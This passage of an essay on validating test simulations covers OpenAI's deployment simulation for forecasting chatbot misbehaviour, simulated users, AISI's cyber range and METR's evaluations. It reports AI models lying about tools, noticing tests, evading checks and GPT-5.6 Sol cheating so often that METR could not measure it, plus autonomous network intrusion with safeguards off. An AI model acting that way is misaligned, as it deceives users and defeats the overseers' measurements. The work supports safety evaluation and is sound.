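A good safety record is weaker evidence about the simulator than about the car. If the simulator were badly wrong about braking distances, the real cars could still be safe for other reasons. Nobody knows what a Waymo car would have done in Chandler in 2012, so that simulation, unlike a hindcast, has no known outcome to check against. Developers can test a simulator more directly by giving it the moments before a real Waymo crash and checking whether it reproduces the crash. They could also publish the collision rate it predicts for a new city and then count the collisions there.

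### Legal rules on simulators

European regulators accept simulation as evidence, but the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, list five properties to assess: what the simulation can do and the risks of using it, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skills and processes its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its driving conditions. The manufacturer must document the simulator's assumptions and limits, verify the code, validate the results against physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

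This is validation for a stated use, much as Parker recommends for climate models. If a simulator has matched track tests of emergency braking on dry roads, that is some reason to trust it for that purpose, but no reason to trust its predictions of how a cyclist will react to a hesitant robotaxi. Track tests are good for checking tyres, brakes and sensors, but much less useful for learning how people around the car will behave, because the pedestrians on a test track are usually dummies.

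United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving, which fed into the UN's work on a binding global regulation, use the same five properties. They place simulation alongside track tests, tests in real traffic, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. Only monitoring can show whether the simulated crash rates were right, and it requires mileage as well as crash reports. IIHS wants the American regulator to make every robotaxi company disclose its mileage. Waymo supports better reporting requirements, and the industry has proposed a national data repository in Congress, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that legislation there has stalled.

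## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before release

OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation to predict how often a chatbot will misbehave. The company replays real conversations with an unreleased model, then checks its predictions against real use after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the method in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

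### How the method works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Software removes identifying information from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, and researchers then draw random user messages from them. They delete GPT-5.2's reply to each chosen message and everything after it, and GPT-5.4 writes a new reply. If a user had spent six messages planning a holiday and then asked for the total cost, GPT-5.4 would see those messages, GPT-5.2's earlier answers and the question about cost.

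An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, then write and freeze a grader's instructions for each kind. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags, so 40 flags in 200,000 replies gives a predicted rate of 20 per 100,000. After release, the same graders read GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

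The simulation stops after one reply because the user's next message was a response to the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

A random sample of real messages contains harmless and risky requests in the proportions that users send them, so the researchers don't have to weight the flagged share by how common each kind of request is.

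The study covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates for each of the last three models from its predecessor, which gave 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were hindcasts.

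All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's use, possibly a part with less misbehaviour, since people may choose temporary chats for requests they don't want on record.

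### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI's usual safety test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that earlier models handled badly. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, so Williams and colleagues could compare it with deployment simulation 27 times over the three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

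The simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts is less solid than it sounds. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. It's fair to count these as misses, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. But without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven, a difference of only two cases. The simulation's successes on extremism also depend on very few replies. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which in a run of about 200,000 replies would be the difference between one flagged reply and two.

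In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about as often as a coin toss would. The direction of a small change hardly matters, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be small. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that replies helping with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but they rose by about a quarter.

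### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median multiplicative error of 1.5. This is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5 if the observed rate is 15, as does a forecast of 15 if the observed rate is 10.

That would be accurate enough for many decisions, but for GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 did about as well. Based on the published rates, the simulation's median error over the 20 behaviours was 1.47, compared with 1.53 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates (on a logarithmic scale) across all 60 pairs, but this is mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For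 GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the outcomes was 0.88 for the simulated rates and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

The averages hide some large successes and failures. These are six of the 20 behaviours, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| | Simulation | No change | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
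| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result, because the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison in advance, with a score that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the outcome. For rare behaviours, the penalty for predicting a rate *p* when the real rate is *q*, compared with a perfect forecast, is roughly

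penalty = q × ln(q / p) − q + p

A forecast of half the true rate is therefore penalised a hundred times as heavily for a behaviour with a rate of 300 per 100,000 as for one with a rate of 3. On this score, the simulation did better than "no change" on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence that it is the better method). Its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its good forecast for lying about tools.

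OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of them, the simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of "no change". Large changes are what a developer most needs to know about, but choosing behaviours because they changed guarantees that a "no change" forecast will do badly, much as replaying fatal crashes guarantees that the human drivers will. On the nine other behaviours, the simulation's forecast was closer for only three. Williams and colleagues explain that the simulator has some built-in bias, which matters most when the real change is small.

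### The largest miss

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when a model uses its browsing tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2 to 1.7 under GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was in the wrong direction and too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.2. By the formula above, the penalty is about 73 per 100,000 replies for the simulation and about 17 for "no change".

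Chance can't explain the underestimate. The predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four flags in about 200,000 simulated replies, while the real rate would have produced about 70. If the model wrote 10 million replies a day, OpenAI would have expected 170 cases and seen 3,520.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues compared three rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The first is the forecast, in which the model replied to messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. The second comes from running the same simulator on messages from GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. The third is the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies. The first two differ only in the conversations used, so their ratio measures the effect of changed user traffic. The second and third come from the same kind of traffic, so their ratio measures how far the simulator departs from real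 use.

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulator gives 15 on the new conversations, and the real rate is 30. Changed traffic accounts for a factor of 1.5 and poor simulation for a factor of 2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. The two errors can also cancel. If the rates were 10, 20 and 10, the forecast would match the real rate even though each error was a factor of 2.

For GPT-5.4, changed traffic alone would have caused no error larger than a factor of about 2.5. The calculator forecast was off by a factor of 21, so poor simulation must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since corrected. That is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browsing tool. It is also better news for the method than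 changed traffic would be, because engineers can repair a simulator but can't know in advance what users will ask.

The traffic error could probably shrink too. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better. Because of the weekly variation, "the observed rate" describes only the second and third weeks after release, when the researchers measured it.

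### How blind the forecast was

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. After the release they made the simulator more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. These were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes used for the test until 21 April, but they came more than six weeks too late to inform the decision to release the model.

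The original forecasts did less well and were not significantly better than "no change" (p = 0.64) or than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts were much better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found two mistakes in their baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After they corrected both, the p-value was 0.047, but they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. Readers can follow these changes only because Williams and colleagues published every version, which most evaluation papers don't do.

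The more realistic simulator didn't improve every estimate. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives a figure of 99.9534%, which implies about 47 harassing replies per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 63.4, so if OpenAI measured all three in the same way, the revision made this forecast worse.

### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

A more basic problem is that the same graders, all versions of GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, produced both the predicted and the observed rates. Any mistake they make equally often on simulated and real replies affects both rates, so comparing the rates can't reveal it.

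Suppose a grader catches every reply that conceals uncertainty but also flags 200 innocent replies in every 100,000. If 40 replies per 100,000 really conceal uncertainty, the forecast and the outcome will both be 240. They agree perfectly even though five out of six flags are false. If the next model conceals uncertainty twice as often, the graded rate rises only from 240 to 280, which the study would class as a small change. If the grader instead missed nine in ten cases and raised no false flags, forecast and outcome could agree at 4 per 100,000 when the true rate is 40.

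The study therefore validates forecasts of how often GPT-5 Thinking will flag a new model's replies. The comparison provides no evidence about whether those flags are correct. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from graders that may be imperfect, and they reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards.

OpenAI's own reports suggest that the concern is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast an increase in fabricated facts, the category with the largest penalty in the GPT-5.4 test. But it warned that some of the flags may be false, because the software that removes personal information from conversations may distort the grading, possibly more for one of the two models being compared than for the other. The card also reports a worse score for hate on Challenging Prompts. That result came from requests to translate hateful text, and translating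 such text doesn't break OpenAI's rules.

Using one grader for both measurements is still sensible, because with two different graders a bad forecast would look the same as a difference in grading. But the comparison lacks an independent measurement of the outcome by people. At the observed rates, about 700,000 conversations would produce roughly 250 flags for calculator hacking, which one person could read in a day. All 20 behaviours together would produce about 10,000 flags, which would take one person two months at two minutes each. Reading them would expose the false flags, but not the cases that the graders missed.

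OpenAI ran a small check of this kind on a different grader, the monitor that looks for misbehaviour by its internal coding agents. The monitor gave the correct severity or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. OpenAI also removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test whether it could recognise new kinds. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but it gave fewer than half of them a serious rating. Human reviewers mostly read only the cases rated serious.

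### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, and these have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. To test realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.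 This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

This is impressive, but GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the simulator and the judge may miss the same flaws. A direct comparison of misbehaviour rates is better evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. That is the easiest case, though, because a model that repeats its earlier steps can receive the original tool responses. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation helps less when a new model approaches the task differently, as a more capable one often will.

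OpenAI now uses these simulations for release decisions. It found that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always in minor ways. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI also drew many of its observations about GPT-5.6 Sol from deployment simulation, including that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Given random variation alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

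### Whether the models noticed

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Williams and colleagues checked how often this was likely to happen. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it:

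| | Real use | Simulation | Staged alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

Real conversations sometimes look like tests because people try out a chatbot's abilities or paste in their homework. Oddly, the model mentioned tests less often in the simulation than in real use. One reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which seems to happen less in a simulation without simulated tools.

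The coding replay for GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged which run was real, it picked Astra's simulated run only 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which is some evidence that awareness didn't produce the improvement. But this excludes only awareness that a model writes down. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so Astra may mention tests more often in all settings. Comparing the simulation with Astra's own rate in real internal use would show whether it does.

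### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time.

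*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to estimate how many users a failure will affect. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although nobody in 2023 had seen a model do it.

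The forecasts were worst for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

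Sheahan and Carroll then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging alignment tests, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Such close agreement is surprising because one ranking comes from ordinary chats and the other from staged crises. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misalignment. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

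### Failures that are too rare or too new

OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a run of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in about 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurs more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. This conclusion also depends on the audit never overlooking a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence for that is a single case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found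 before GPT-5.1's release but which was unusually common.

Testers could detect rarer failures by using more computing power, or by deliberately sampling conversations in which trouble is more likely and then correcting for the selection. If 1% of conversations contain 90% of the failures, for example, testers could replay many more of that 1% and give each failure they find there less weight. But a sample of old conversations can't include requests that nobody made until the new model could carry them out. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They recommend using it alongside adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to provoke rare and severe failures.

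## Parts of reality that a test leaves out or replaces

Every simulation has *unresolved components*, parts of reality that it doesn't represent directly and that its makers have to omit or replace. For example, OpenAI's deployment simulation stops after one reply, and its replays of coding tasks use a language model in place of real tools.

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide, and calculates one temperature and one humidity for each. A single cloud may be only a kilometre wide, so the model can't represent it. But modellers can't ignore clouds, which reflect sunlight and trap heat. They instead estimate how much of each box is cloudy from the box's averages. One simple formula is

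cloud cover = 1 − √((1 − humidity) / (1 − critical humidity))

where the critical humidity is the level at which clouds begin to form. In a box with 90% relative humidity, a critical value of 80% gives 29% cloud cover, and a critical value of 70% gives 42%. No instrument can measure the right value, because a real region of that size has damp and dry patches. Modellers therefore tune numbers like this one until the simulated planet reflects about as much sunlight as satellites observe.

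A formula tuned to today's clouds may be inaccurate for clouds in a warmer world. The models available for the UN climate panel's 2021 report produced estimates from 1.8°C to 5.6°C for how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The estimates varied mainly because the models handled clouds differently. The panel's likely range was narrower, 2.5°C to 4°C, because the panel also used evidence from past climates and observed warming.

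### Five treatments

The simplest treatment is to leave the component out and argue which way the omission pushes the result. Waymo's researchers did this when they replayed fatal crashes with another driver who never reacted. This probably made Waymo's software look worse than it was, so the omission doesn't undermine the claim that the software avoids most such crashes. The treatment is defensible when all the omissions push the result the same way and the claim needs only an upper or lower bound, such as "at least 80%". If some omissions make the test easier and others make it harder, the result is neither kind of bound.

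Testers can also use a stand-in and validate it separately. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys language models that stand in for websites, terminals, tools and users. It cites a study in which such models predicted the next state of some simple text environments with about 99% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, if errors are independent, only 37% of 100-step runs would be free of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). The validation has to cover interactions of the same length and kind as those in the test, and measure the quantity that the claim is about.

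A third option is to fit a correction to real data, as climate modellers do. If a staged test gave deception rates ten times too high for several earlier models, its makers could divide the next model's rate by ten. They should check the correction on cases they didn't use to calculate it, and rely on it only for models and conditions similar to those cases.

When nobody knows which version of a component is right, testers can try several and report the range of results. This works well if every version leads to the same conclusion. But if all the versions share a fault, the range is misleading because the true result may lie outside it.

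Finally, testers can declare the question unsettled. This is the right choice when the other treatments fail, provided they also explain what evidence would settle it and how to make decisions in the meantime. It does not justify skipping a check that would have taken a few hours.

### Simulated users compared with people

Language models that play the user are among the most common stand-ins in AI testing. Two studies checked them on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer asks for something, such as a refund, and the agent must follow company rules while looking up and changing records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

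*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in the United States, who role-played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any difference in its success rate came from the customer.

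The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. The margin of error for the 495 human conversations is only about 4 points, so chance can't explain a gap that large. A developer who tested with that model would see a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%, and would miss about two in five failures.

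Customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to serve than people because they were polite, patient and well organised. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one task, a man returning an air purifier typed only his name and postcode, later wasn't sure which order he meant, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three.

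Even the human figure may be too high for ordinary customers. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which, according to an AI judge, the person had played the role and answered the survey properly. That probably removed some of the careless and confused people who are hardest for an agent to help. The participants also had written instructions and no money at stake, so they only approximated real customers, though much more closely than simulated users did.

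Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave success rates below the human rate, so the range across all 31 simulators includes the human rate. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the low results to these models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. If the range includes the human rate because some simulators are too helpful and others can't follow their instructions, there is little reason to expect the same on the next benchmark.

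### Who is simulated worst

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first tested GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched from the older simulated customer to the newer one between yearly tests could therefore report a 9-point improvement without having changed the agent.

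To compare the simulation with people, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level, so the agent's simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. It overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% of the time with people.

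Part of this pattern is probably chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), which puts the task in the hardest level. Any new measurement, with people or with the same simulator, would then tend to show a higher success rate. The opposite happens with tasks on which the agent got lucky. When the researchers reran the simulation with less polite customers, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. They took this as evidence that the results depend on the prompt, but a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level three times in four even with the same prompt. The finding that simulators are too optimistic on average is better supported, because Zhou and colleagues found the same with a different agent and different people.

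To compare groups, Seshadri and colleagues averaged the gap between simulated and human success over the six levels. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average simulation error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
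| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated customers were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants. But each group had only about 40 people, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of around 5 points by chance, and the ranking of the groups is rough. The comparison between the two American dialects is more reliable because it includes three age groups. Over all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A test with a single simulated customer gives only one success rate, so it can't show these differences between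 groups.

The simulation also misrepresented why conversations fail. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of those with people, where the customer had more often misunderstood or left something out. Engineers who relied on the simulation would focus on the agent's mistakes and spend too little time helping it handle confused customers.

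### Why better prompts didn't fix the simulators

Correcting a few of a simulator's visible habits doesn't guarantee a better simulation. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and getting annoyed after errors. As intended, it became less polite, in 28% of messages instead of 44% (people were at 11%). But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its score on an index of resemblance to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 (people score 92.7 when compared with one another), and the gap between simulated and human success rates grew. The experiment was small, and a better prompt may exist.

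A correction can also reduce error for one group and increase it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues limited politeness, the average error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

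The most practical approach is therefore to keep the simulator and validate it with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. About 300 human conversations would measure a success rate near 64% to within 5 or 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a 14-point inflation but not to distinguish two agents of similar quality. Claims about how well an agent serves a particular group require conversations with members of that group, and without them the question should stay open.

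### Missing defenders

Security tests usually leave out the people who would try to stop an attack. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for testing hacking ability. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy is a much harder test than the small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to defeat in April, when AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

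Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

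Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% confidence level (0.78¹² is about 0.05). But that rate applies only to this network under these conditions. Repeated runs don't show how many other networks the model could defeat, because AISI's sample contains only one network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest list of what the range lacked. The table combines it with other reported conditions. The right-hand column is a judgement about direction and not something that AISI measured:

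| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the models |
|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, responding to alerts | Easier |
| More starting access than intended, through a setup error | Easier |
| Some built-in Windows protections switched off | Easier |
| Software updates only from before September 2026 | Easier |
| A narrow goal | Easier |
| The models' own safeguards disabled | Easier than for the public versions |
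| No real employees and no neglected old systems | Harder |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human helping the model | Harder |
| A small network without cloud services | Unclear |

The network's machines had automated protection, but the test left out other features of real companies, some of which would make an attack easier and others harder. The result of 12 out of 12 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for success against real companies. Engadget reports AISI's view that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities. That is reasonable for this network, since a larger budget or an expert's help could only add to what the models did, but they might do worse against a company with people watching for attacks.

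The effect of those people could be very large or very small. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. A run of the median length, 15.4 hours, would then go unnoticed about 20% of the time. With a 1% chance per hour, it would go unnoticed 86% of the time. Both detection rates are invented, and a model that knew about the defenders might work more slowly and quietly. Varying the assumed detection rate gives a spread too wide to be useful, so someone has to measure the team's effect, for example by running the same range with a real security team.

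Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that the results aren't evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. They also don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. That seems right, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one and aren't closely monitored.

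The result does support the narrower claim that both Astra models, with their safeguards off and some initial access, can take over a small, well-secured network without human help and for a few hundred dollars if nobody is actively defending it. It also supports the claim that they are far better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the range lacked the same things for every model. This is probably enough for deciding how quickly to fix a company's security, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how many companies will suffer such an attack next year.

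Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes would show how much the setup error mattered, but the test would still leave out the defenders.

### Untidy work

Tests of AI agents also leave out much of what makes ordinary work awkward, such as vague goals and colleagues who change their minds. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained. In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR's researchers tried to measure how much these omissions matter. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and the need to coordinate with others. Each task got one point for every feature it had.

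The rated tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The test therefore leaves out much of the work people most want to know about.

Among tasks of the same length, agents' success rate was roughly 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. A developer could correct for this. If agents succeed half the time on tasks of a certain length and average messiness, they should succeed about 36% of the time on equally long tasks with a messiness score of 5. But for a project that scores 12, the same correction gives an impossible success rate of −20%. The relation must change somewhere beyond the tasks METR rated, and we can't tell where from its data. Cloud formulas have the same weakness when modellers apply them to a climate unlike the one they were tuned to.

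The researchers also compared progress on messier and tidier tasks, and found that agents were improving at similar rates on both. This is some evidence that the growth in time horizons isn't confined to tidy work, even though agents perform worse on messy work. But even the messier tasks were tidy compared with office work. The ratings also depend on judgement, and messy tasks may be harder for reasons that the 16 features don't capture. Records of real work, such as OpenAI's figures on its researchers' tasks, are better evidence because nobody has to guess how messy the work was.

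### An evaluation that left the main figure open

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol unintentionally failed to measure how well the model would do if it followed the rules, because the model cheated too often. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on which of three ways METR used to count the cheating.

Counting cheating as failure gave the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, but ignores whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. It might have, so the figure should be too low. However, METR warns that the result also depends on how well it detects cheating, and any cheating it missed would make the figure too high. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

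Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval had an upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the test set no useful upper limit on the model's ability.

METR still answered the question that mattered most for OpenAI's decision. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, so it didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That threshold is so high that a rough answer may be enough, so it was reasonable for METR to reach a conclusion without settling the time horizon.

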